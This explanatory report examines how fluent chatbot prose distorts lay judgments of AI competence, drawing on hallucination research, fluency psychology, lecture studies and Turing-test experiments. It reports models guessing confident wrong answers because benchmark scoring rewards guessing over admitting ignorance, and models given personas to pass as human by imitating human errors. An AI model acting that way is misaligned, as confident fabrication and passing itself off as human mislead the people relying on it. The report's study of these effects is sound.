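# How fluent conversation distorts lay judgments of AI capability

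## What a listener can infer from fluent speech

People who are not specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) often judge what an AI system can do from how well it talks. These systems are mostly chatbots, which are large language models (LLMs) set up for conversation. Developers train LLMs on very large amounts of text to produce language. A lay judgment is an estimate of a system's abilities by someone without specialist knowledge of AI or of the task. A chatbot is fluent when its replies are grammatical, coherent, well organised and apt. Researchers disagree about how far fluency misleads people, and in which direction.

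Fluent speech is better evidence of knowledge when it comes from a person than when it comes from a chatbot. Suppose a British traveller asks a travel agent whether she needs insurance for a week in Spain, and the agent clearly tells her that it is compulsory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. She has fair reason to believe the agent, because someone who can state a rule that clearly has usually dealt with the question before, and someone who has not will often hesitate or go off to check. A chatbot can give the same answer in equally good prose. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT "Do I need travel insurance?", it replied that insurance is mandatory for Schengen visits. Both answers are wrong, because the law requires insurance only of people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not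 need.

### How a chatbot comes to write fluently

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how these models are trained and used. In the first stage of training, the model receives some text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers next adjust the same numbers using sample instructions with good responses, and using people's preferences between responses. In use, the model generates its reply one token at a time from the probabilities it produces. The product around it may add web search, stored notes or other tools. On one test of current facts, search results raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0%.

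Grammar and orderly exposition recur in nearly every training document, so a language model learns them for all subjects at once, but a particular fact may appear in the training text only once, or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the requested format.

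"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a mathematical explanation for why models make more errors on some kinds of facts than on others. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from errors, and a model's error rate when writing is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when sorting. Spelling follows regularities, so the sorting is easy and misspellings are rare, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training does not fully fix this, because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better, on average, than admitting ignorance.

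### Four inferences from one answer

The traveller might conclude from a fluent reply about insurance that the answer is true. She might also think the speaker is generally capable and would deal just as well with a delayed flight or a lost passport. She might think the speaker understands the rule and could work out what would change if she held a different passport. And she might think the speaker has a mind, with beliefs and perhaps a wish to help her.

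People seldom need to separate these conclusions in ordinary life. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that everyday sentences draw on the speaker's knowledge, reasoning and goals, so we can learn about other people's minds from what they say. But the conclusions are logically separate. A pocket calculator is good at arithmetic, yet hardly anyone credits it with a mind, and an expert who understands a subject can still get a date wrong.

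Each conclusion also needs a different check. The traveller can check one answer by looking up the rule. To judge general ability, she would need answers to many other questions. To judge understanding, she would need to change the details of the case and see whether the answers change correctly. Even then, "understanding" has two senses. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, and argues that current models show a good deal of the first in bounded domains and none of the second. Someone who says a chatbot "understands insurance" may therefore be right in the functional sense but wrong in the human one.

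There is no agreed test for a mind, and conversational signs are a poor substitute. In the experiment reported in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked with teammates over text and then judged whether those teammates were human or AI. To explain their judgments, they cited cues such as quick replies, repetition, tone and engagement. Most of the themes in these explanations were about as common when the judgment was wrong as when it was right.

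### Capability and reliability

"Generally able" is also ambiguous because it can refer to capability, which is what a system can do under good conditions, or reliability, which is how dependably the system does it in ordinary use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on one set of general research tasks and one set of simulated customer service tasks, running each task five times.

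One of their measures scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. If its runs are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, it has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only about a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A demonstration shows something close to the higher figure, but the lower one matters more to a person who depends on the agent every day. Consistency was low across all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

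Chatbots are similarly uneven when they answer the public's questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the replies to 22 of those questions. Many replies were accurate, but others presented outdated information as current or one UK nation's rules as UK-wide. In a handful of cases, replies to the same question were plainly inconsistent. Britain's Open Data Institute found very high variance in chatbots' answers about government services, with a long tail of poor ones. So although one good conversation shows that a chatbot can give a good answer, it doesn't show how often the chatbot will do so.

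### What distortion means

A sign is a diagnostic cue for something if it is more likely to appear when that thing is present than when it is absent. The ratio of those two likelihoods measures the cue's strength. In this report, distortion means judging a machine as if a cue had the same strength for machines as for people, when its strength differs.

To use invented numbers, suppose that 90% of people who can answer a question correctly sound fluent when they answer it, compared with 20% of people who can't. The strength of the cue is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. If a listener starts out 50% confident that a speaker can answer correctly, a fluent answer should raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Now suppose that a chatbot sounds fluent in 99% of its correct answers and 97% of its wrong ones. The strength of the cue is then 99 ÷ 97, or about 1.02, and the same listener should move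 only to about 50.5%. A listener who applies the human figure to the chatbot would be about 31 percentage points too confident.

The size of the mistake depends on where the listener starts:

| Belief before the answer | After a fluent answer, at the strength for people | After a fluent answer, at the strength for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 82% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 98.8% | 95.1% |

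Distortion does little harm when a chatbot is nearly always right. The listener's confidence is then close to correct because the chatbot is accurate, even though its fluency is almost worthless as a cue.

The same invented figures can also produce the opposite error. Since 10% of competent people and 80% of incompetent ones answer clumsily, a clumsy answer should lower an undecided listener's confidence in a person from 50% to 11%. For the chatbot, 1% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones are clumsy, so confidence in the answer should fall only to 25%. A listener who applies the human figures to the chatbot will therefore trust it too little. A person may also underrate a chatbot because they start out convinced that such systems know nothing. Correcting the weight they give to fluency would not fix that mistaken belief.

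Real cues have changed strength in this way, at least where people write with an LLM's help. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined early versions of papers in three large online archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough proxy for quality, and the team's method of detecting LLM use is imperfect, but the results suggest that a reader who still took elaborate prose as a good sign would be misled by LLM-assisted papers.

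### From fluency to policy

The worry about fluent AI amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. People take fluency as a sign of competence.
2. In AI systems, fluency and competence come apart.
3. So lay beliefs about what AI can do are miscalibrated: people's confidence does not match how often they are right.
4. Those beliefs shape trust in AI, the oversight of it, and policy.

Every step is in dispute, and the miscalibration in step 3 could be underestimation as well as overestimation.

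Psychologists have long studied how ease of reading affects judgments of truth, and some chatbot research is consistent with such an effect. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people grade answers from several models over three rounds. The graders confused correctness with other qualities, and as the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface form and accepted well-formed wrong answers. But the study varied the tasks and scoring sheets, not the fluency of the answers, so it cannot isolate fluency's effect. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) did vary fluency in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, and got the opposite result. Their analysis covered 56 people who played a picture-naming game with a recorded computer voice that either spoke smoothly or began with "uh" and "um". The two voices started with similar competence ratings, but after the game the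 smooth voice's ratings had fallen while the hesitant voice's had held steady. The experiment was small and tested speech, and hesitation is not the same as bad writing, but the result counts against any simple rule that greater fluency makes a speaker seem more capable.

The gap between fluency and competence varies widely between models. Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as "Battle for Wagner", for *PhantomBench* and questioned six widely used models about all of them. The models failed to reject the thing or decline to answer in 16.2% of replies when asked whether it exists, and in 33.4% when asked what its name means. Across all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for one model to 73.3% for another. All six models are small and most are old, so these rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

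The gap also changes over time. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a European Broadcasting Union study, journalists assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found a significant problem in almost half. But in the part of the study comparable with earlier BBC work, the share had fallen from 51% to 37%.

The third step follows only if people fail to adjust, but sometimes they do. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before LLMs, a well-tailored application took effort and predicted good work. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less. Once LLMs were in wide use, tailoring stopped predicting whether the job would be completed, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

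Those employers could see whether they got working code, but chatbot users often lack that feedback. Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 27,000 chatbot transcripts in *A paradox of AI fluency*, where "fluency" means the user's skill with AI. They found that novices more often had conversations that seemed to end well but had missed the mark. So novices, who have the most to learn about judging fluent speech, may be the least likely to notice when it misleads them.

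There is also evidence that people underestimate AI, but it is harder to interpret. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have thought too little of GPT-4, but a later trial suggests that the way they worked with it mattered at least as much. In that trial, doctor and AI each made a separate assessment before the AI combined them, and doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

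Lin argues that people who dismiss LLMs as mere parrots understate the risks of unreliability and misuse, while people who see them as nearly persons pull debate towards premature questions about AI rights. Some such beliefs are already written into publishing policies. Those of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both state that LLMs cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Such policies may not change behaviour. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, but their rates of AI-assisted writing did not differ detectably from those of journals without one.

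## Ease of processing and the fluency heuristic

Psychologists have studied fluency for more than forty years, usually meaning processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads, understands or recalls something. Processing fluency is part of the reader's experience, whereas conversational fluency is a property of the text. The two often occur together, since clear sentences are usually easier to read than muddled ones. But a chatbot's well-organised account of visa law may be hard to follow for a traveller who doesn't know the terms, and a misspelt message from a friend may be easy to read. Research on processing fluency therefore applies to a chatbot only where its answers are easy for the person reading them.

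The term "fluency heuristic" is also ambiguous. In loose usage, it means the rule of thumb that ease of processing is a sign of truth or quality. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* (2016), a study of a real course, applies this idea to presentations, saying that audiences often take one that feels easy to process as a good one and may rate it more highly even if the content is the same. In the strict sense, the term refers to a rule about memory and does not concern prose.

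### The strict rule

Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig set out the strict version in 2005 as part of a computer model of memory. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, then tested it on people. The rule is for deciding which of two things has more of some quantity, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants:

1. Check whether you recognise both names. If you recognise only one, choose that one (this is a separate rule, the recognition heuristic). If you recognise neither, guess or use other knowledge.
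2. If you recognise both, compare how quickly you recalled each one. If the difference is under about a tenth of a second, it is too small to notice, so guess.
3. Otherwise, choose the name you recalled faster.

Schwikert and Curran (2014) give the example of someone who recognises both Boston and Tulsa but retrieves Boston more quickly. Using the fluency heuristic, that person would choose Boston as the more populous city.

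The strict rule could affect judgments of AI through a system's name rather than through anything the system writes. Someone who has heard of both ChatGPT and a less famous rival, and knows nothing else about them, might recall "ChatGPT" faster and conclude that it is the more capable system.

### When speed of recall is informative

The fluency heuristic is reasonable when speed of recall tracks the quantity being judged. It plausibly does for city populations, because newspapers mention big cities more often than small ones, each mention strengthens a reader's memory of the name, and people retrieve stronger memories faster. If any of these links is weak, the heuristic does little better than chance. A recent burst of news can also make a small city's name come to mind quickly.

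Hertwig and colleagues tested how well the speed of recognising a name predicts quantities such as population or wealth. They asked 160 students in Basel to indicate, as fast as they could, whether they recognised the names of US cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires. The team then took every pair of recognised names with a noticeable gap in speed and checked whether the name recognised faster had the higher population, revenue, sales or wealth. The validity of speed as a cue is the proportion of these pairs in which it did, so guessing at random would score about 0.5. Validity was 0.66 for cities and 0.58 for both companies and musicians. It tended to be higher where the gap in speed was larger.

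People can also sense these gaps. In a second study, 120 students tried to say which of two names they had recognised faster. Their median accuracy was 76% when the gap exceeded a tenth of a second, and close to chance when it was smaller.

To test whether people's choices follow the rule, the team asked 80 students in Berlin to pick the larger of two cities or companies, or the better-selling of two musicians. Where the rule applied, their choices matched it in 74% of city pairs, 63% of company pairs and 68% of musician pairs. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because people who know the answer will match the rule whenever it is right. If a person is right with probability a, and the rule is independently right with probability v, they agree with probability av + (1 − a)(1 − v). The students' agreement exceeded this baseline by an average of 16 percentage points for cities, 11 for companies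 and 15 for musicians.

Even so, speed might not have caused the choices, because people tend to know more about the cities they recall quickly. The last study therefore manipulated speed directly. Fifty students first decided whether each city name in a series had an odd or even number of syllables, which made those names easier to recall later. When they then had to pick the larger city in each pair, they chose the one from the syllable task 55% of the time, against the 50% expected if the task had no effect. This is a small effect from a very slight intervention. It is also a clear case of the heuristic going wrong, since counting a city's syllables has no bearing on its population.

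Advertisers exploit the same weakness. Hertwig and colleagues point out that companies pay large sums to make product names easy to recall, and that a product with a more easily recalled name isn't necessarily better. They also cite evidence that people rely on the rule mainly when they have no other relevant knowledge. If that holds for AI, fame should affect judgments most among people who have never used the systems they are comparing.

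### Repeated claims

Psychologists have found much more evidence for the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. In a typical experiment, people read statements that few of them could know to be true or false. Later they rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time.

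The evidence for this estimate has weaknesses. Results varied widely, small studies with null results seem to be missing from the record, and Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias. But the effect remained after the correction, and the low-risk studies did not differ significantly from the rest. An earlier review of 51 studies produced a broadly similar estimate.

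The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that repetition makes them easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues also describe a newer account, in which repetition strengthens the links between the memories a statement calls up, making the statement seem more coherent. Both accounts may be right, so even the best-supported effect in this literature does not by itself show that ease of processing changes belief.

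Researchers have found the effect even among people who had the relevant knowledge or a financial incentive to be accurate, although repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. But the link between ease and truth can change with experience. In one experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, participants who had learned to associate ease with falsehood showed the reverse effect. The employers on Freelancer.com seem to have made a similar adjustment when they stopped paying extra for tailored applications after LLMs made them easy to write.

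Repetition may make the source of a claim seem more credible, as well as the claim itself. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports this effect in four preregistered experiments. A chatbot could therefore gain credibility if its users repeatedly see the same claim, in its own answers or elsewhere. A chatbot that writes badly but repeats itself might gain just as much.

### Legible print

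Repetition changes more than how easily people process a statement, so some researchers have made text easier to see without changing its wording. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often.

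The finding that people judge statements truer when high colour contrast makes them easier to read has not held up well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments with statements in high or low contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which confirmed that they were easier to read, but did not judge them truer, even when an easy statement came unexpectedly after a run of hard ones. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect of contrast appeared less robust than earlier work had suggested.

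*Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes recent research in which people's judgments of truth depended more on how easily they understood a statement than on how easily they could see it. Ease of understanding is also more relevant to chatbots, because their answers differ from other on-screen text in wording and organisation but hardly at all in legibility. The failed colour experiments therefore count against a general rule that anything easy to process seems true, but they don't settle whether clear explanations seem truer than obscure ones.

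Hard-to-read fonts do not seem to help people solve problems. In a well-known experiment with 40 participants, people solved more counterintuitive maths problems when the font was hard to read, and the proposed explanation was that difficulty makes people think more carefully. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016) reports that the more than 7,000 people in the pooled data solved an average of 1.43 problems out of 3 in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one. The hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found little sign that they prompted more analytic reasoning. So there is little reason to expect chatbot users to check harder-to-read answers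 more carefully.

### Confident advisers

A speaker can be confident without being easy to follow. The confidence heuristic is the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Suppose two advisers each pick ten shares they expect to rise, and seven of each adviser's picks do. The first gave every pick a 70% chance of rising, and the second gave every pick 95%. They picked equally well, but only the first was well calibrated, and someone using the confidence heuristic would prefer the second.

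In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. In the second and third, confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable, and in the third it also affected how many correct judgments the students thought the adviser had made.

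Not everyone responds this way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain, since strong confidence is then appropriate. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", roughly the enjoyment of effortful thinking, more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. Both results may be right, because enjoying thought and stopping to question a first impression are different traits, but together they make it hard to predict who will resist a confident chatbot.

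### Polished lecturers

A hoax lecture from 1973 is the best-known demonstration that delivery can hide a lack of content. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, called him Dr Fox, gave him an impressive false biography and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to Armstrong (1980), 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, heard the talk over three occasions. It consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, but the listeners described it as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

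Naftulin's team did not ask the listeners how much they had learned, test them, or compare the lecture with a dull one. The study therefore does not prove that a good performer can make an audience believe it has learned something, although people often cite the lecture as proof.

In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), Ware and Williams recorded the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The lecture covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and the actor delivered it at each of these three levels once expressively, with enthusiasm and humour, and once flatly. They analysed results from 207 students, who each watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

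| Teaching points | Test score, expressive delivery | Test score, flat delivery | Rating, expressive delivery | Rating, flat delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 58.0 | 48.7 |
| 14 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 59.1 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 34.4 |

Expressive delivery raised both ratings and test scores, so on average the students who favoured the lively lecturer were not simply fooled. However, the score after the expressive lecture with 4 teaching points was 9.5, the same as after the flat lecture with 26. Four points seem too few to have taught that much. Ware and Williams suggest that a lively lecture might have made students try harder on the test, which would raise scores without any extra learning.

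When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the other two. When it was expressive, their ratings of the lecture with 26 points and the one with 4 did not differ significantly. Besides raising ratings, expressive delivery made them nearly useless for telling a full lecture from an empty one.

Later studies use a subtler contrast. For example, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) had one instructor record a 22-minute lecture twice, once in a strong, confident and deliberate manner and once less fluently. Later studies have not consistently found the learning benefit that Ware and Williams saw. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) state their main result in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Witherby and Carpenter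 (2022) found the same pattern with online lectures. Fluent delivery did not affect what students learned, but it biased their sense of how much they had learned and their evaluations of the instructor.

Good delivery does not always convince students that they have learned, however. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed several groups of students the original Dr Fox video and asked whether they had learned from it, a question the original study had left out. The students again rated the lecture well but did not believe that they had learned from it. This need not conflict with the later studies. Students are unsure how much they have absorbed from a lecture with real content, so delivery can influence their estimate, but after a lecture with no content they cannot identify anything they learned. A chatbot's wrong answer is more like the lecture with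 content, because it usually contains a definite claim that the reader can take away.

### What carries over to chatbots

The lecture studies match the worry about AI most closely because researchers vary how well someone speaks, then ask participants about both the speaker and the content. But a lecturer's delivery combines qualities such as confidence, warmth, gestures and clarity. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* distinguishes this "instructor fluency" from the perceptual fluency in the font and colour experiments. A chatbot's written answer has no gestures, and its length, certainty and ease of reading can vary separately.

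The traveller who reads that insurance is compulsory for visits to the Schengen area might believe it because the sentence was easy to understand, because she had read the claim before, because the chatbot expressed no doubt, or because she liked the chatbot's manner. These explanations lead to different predictions. If ease is responsible, rewriting the answer in legal jargon should make her less sure of it, however firmly it is worded. If the chatbot's confidence is responsible, jargon should make little difference, but adding "I am not certain" should make her less sure. If she believes the claim because she has read it before, a badly written answer should persuade her almost as well as a good one.

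To test the effect of polish alone, researchers would need to give readers the same AI answers, some true and some false, in easier and harder wording, with length and expressed certainty held constant. They would also need to record reading times or ratings of ease, because a null result might otherwise mean only that the "harder" text was not harder to read. Aktepe and Heck could rule that out because they timed their readers. Oliveira and colleagues did not vary fluency, and Jacka and colleagues tested speech, so neither study can replace this experiment.

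Such an experiment should also compare the effect of polish on true and false answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers give plainly written true answers an average confidence of 70% and plainly written false ones 50%. If polish raises these figures to 80% and 60%, readers believe more falsehoods but can still tell true answers from false ones as well as before. If it raises them to 80% and 78%, readers can barely tell them apart. The second outcome would be worse, because readers could not correct for it by trusting every answer a little less. It also more closely resembles Ware and Williams's lecture ratings.

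## Inferring thought from language

Someone who has had a long, articulate conversation with a chatbot may conclude more than that its answers are true. They may conclude that the system thinks well, meaning that it knows a lot and can reason with what it knows. Laid out in full, the inference is:

1. Among people, good language usually goes with good thinking.
2. This system has good language.
3. So this system probably thinks well.

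Most people would accept the first premise from experience, and the second is true of any leading chatbot. The weak point is the unstated assumption that a pattern found among people also holds among machines. An actor who performs a whole Shakespeare play from memory has probably understood it. An audio recording can reproduce the same words just as well, but nobody thinks the recording understands them. The conclusion may still be true of a particular machine, but supporting it requires evidence about machines.

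*AI and its consequences for the written word* discusses the inference from language to thought using a line from the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér, "what is dimly said is dimly thought". People impressed by LLMs seem to turn this into "what is clearly said is clearly thought", which does not follow. Even if all unclear speech comes from unclear thought, clear speech could also come from unclear thought.

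### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues call this inference the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They also describe the opposite fallacy, that a system that is bad at thinking must also be bad at language. Some critics reason this way when they conclude that LLMs can teach linguists nothing about human language because the models have lapses in common sense.

The belief that anything good at language is good at thought is logically equivalent to the belief that anything bad at thought is bad at language. So the enthusiast who sees intelligence in a chatbot's prose and the critic who dismisses the prose because the chatbot gets its sums wrong share an assumption. A system that writes perfect sentences but reasons badly would prove them both wrong.

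To avoid both mistakes, Mahowald and colleagues divide the ability to use language in two. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of a language right. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable even though "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

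A chatbot needs only formal competence to write a grammatical sentence about travel insurance in the Schengen area. It needs knowledge to state the rule correctly, and reasoning to apply it to a traveller with a British passport. If she mentioned three messages ago that she also has an Irish passport, the chatbot must keep track of that. And it needs some social understanding to see that "Do I need travel insurance?" may be a request for advice as well as a question about the law.

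Conversational fluency involves both formal and functional competence, because a fluent reply is appropriate as well as grammatical. A long conversation on varied subjects is therefore some evidence of functional competence, and better evidence than one polished paragraph.

### Evidence from the brain

The case for separating the two kinds of competence comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. According to Mahowald and colleagues, the same network does not respond when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

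Brain damage can impair language and thought separately. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose almost all ability to speak or understand language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Roughly the reverse happens in semantic dementia, where people can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. This loss appears even when they are tested with pictures.

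Aphasia is a counterexample to Tegnér's line, and semantic dementia is one to the idea that good language guarantees good thinking. Neither refutes the first premise, which says only that good language and good thinking usually go together. But if different parts of the brain handle language and thought, the two go together in healthy adults because both parts are working, and a machine could have one without the other.

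However, machines need not work the way brains do. Mahowald and colleagues accept that differently built systems can behave alike, and that a model trained only on text could acquire much of functional competence, because people have written down so much of what they know. They object to inferring thought from language, but do not claim that language models can never think well.

"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" reports that the models of the time were close to the human level in formal competence, meaning knowledge of the rules and patterns of English. One small model, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, scored 86% on a test of grammar, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, was patchy. GPT-3, for example, could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit ones. The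 arithmetic results are out of date, but the distinction between formal and functional competence does not depend on them.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for inferring thought from language. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Because the questioner can raise almost any subject, Turing expected that a machine would need wide abilities to keep up. If nobody could tell the two apart, he argued, there would be no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. He also predicted that by about 2000, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes. People often treat that prediction as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was not part of the test.

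*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the most thorough modern version of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as questioner and human witness. In each game, the questioner chatted with one person and one AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human. Others also received a persona, a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. A third experiment, with 205 online workers, ran for 15 minutes per game.

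| System | Chosen as the human, 5-minute games | Chosen as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A system passes if questioners do no better than chance at picking out the person, so a score of about 50% is enough. Questioners who were merely guessing would also produce that score, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Questioners usually spotted ELIZA, so they were paying attention, and the models with personas still passed. ELIZA scored similarly in an earlier, easier version of the test, in which each judge talked to a single partner. *People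 cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges in that experiment took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time.

These scores are a poor measure of thinking. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write working code and ELIZA could only follow a short script. Adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the underlying model.

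The questioners' methods help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a person, so a machine that answered every question well would have given itself away. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Some questioners judged ELIZA human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude, so even its occasional wins do not show that people thought it clever.

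A smaller experiment in Finland shows how a cue that helps people detect human impostors can mislead them about a machine. In earlier studies where people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, language was the most reliable way to catch them. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to detect ChatGPT 5.2 because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 of their question-by-question assessments, and only 2 of those were correct.

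The result of a Turing test depends on what judges notice as well as on what the machine writes, so a machine can pass even if its writing differs from a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could separate the human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. Human judges used much less of this information. On a scale where 0 is chance, their ability to pick out the AI's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, and their ability to pick out the human's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27.

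These experiments undermine the idea that skill at human conversation is a good measure of a machine's intelligence. None of them measures how much people overrate AI, because calling a witness human is not an estimate of its ability.

### Fluent systems that prove theorems

When Mahowald and colleagues wrote, the most fluent models still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. By the end of 2026, such models had helped solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

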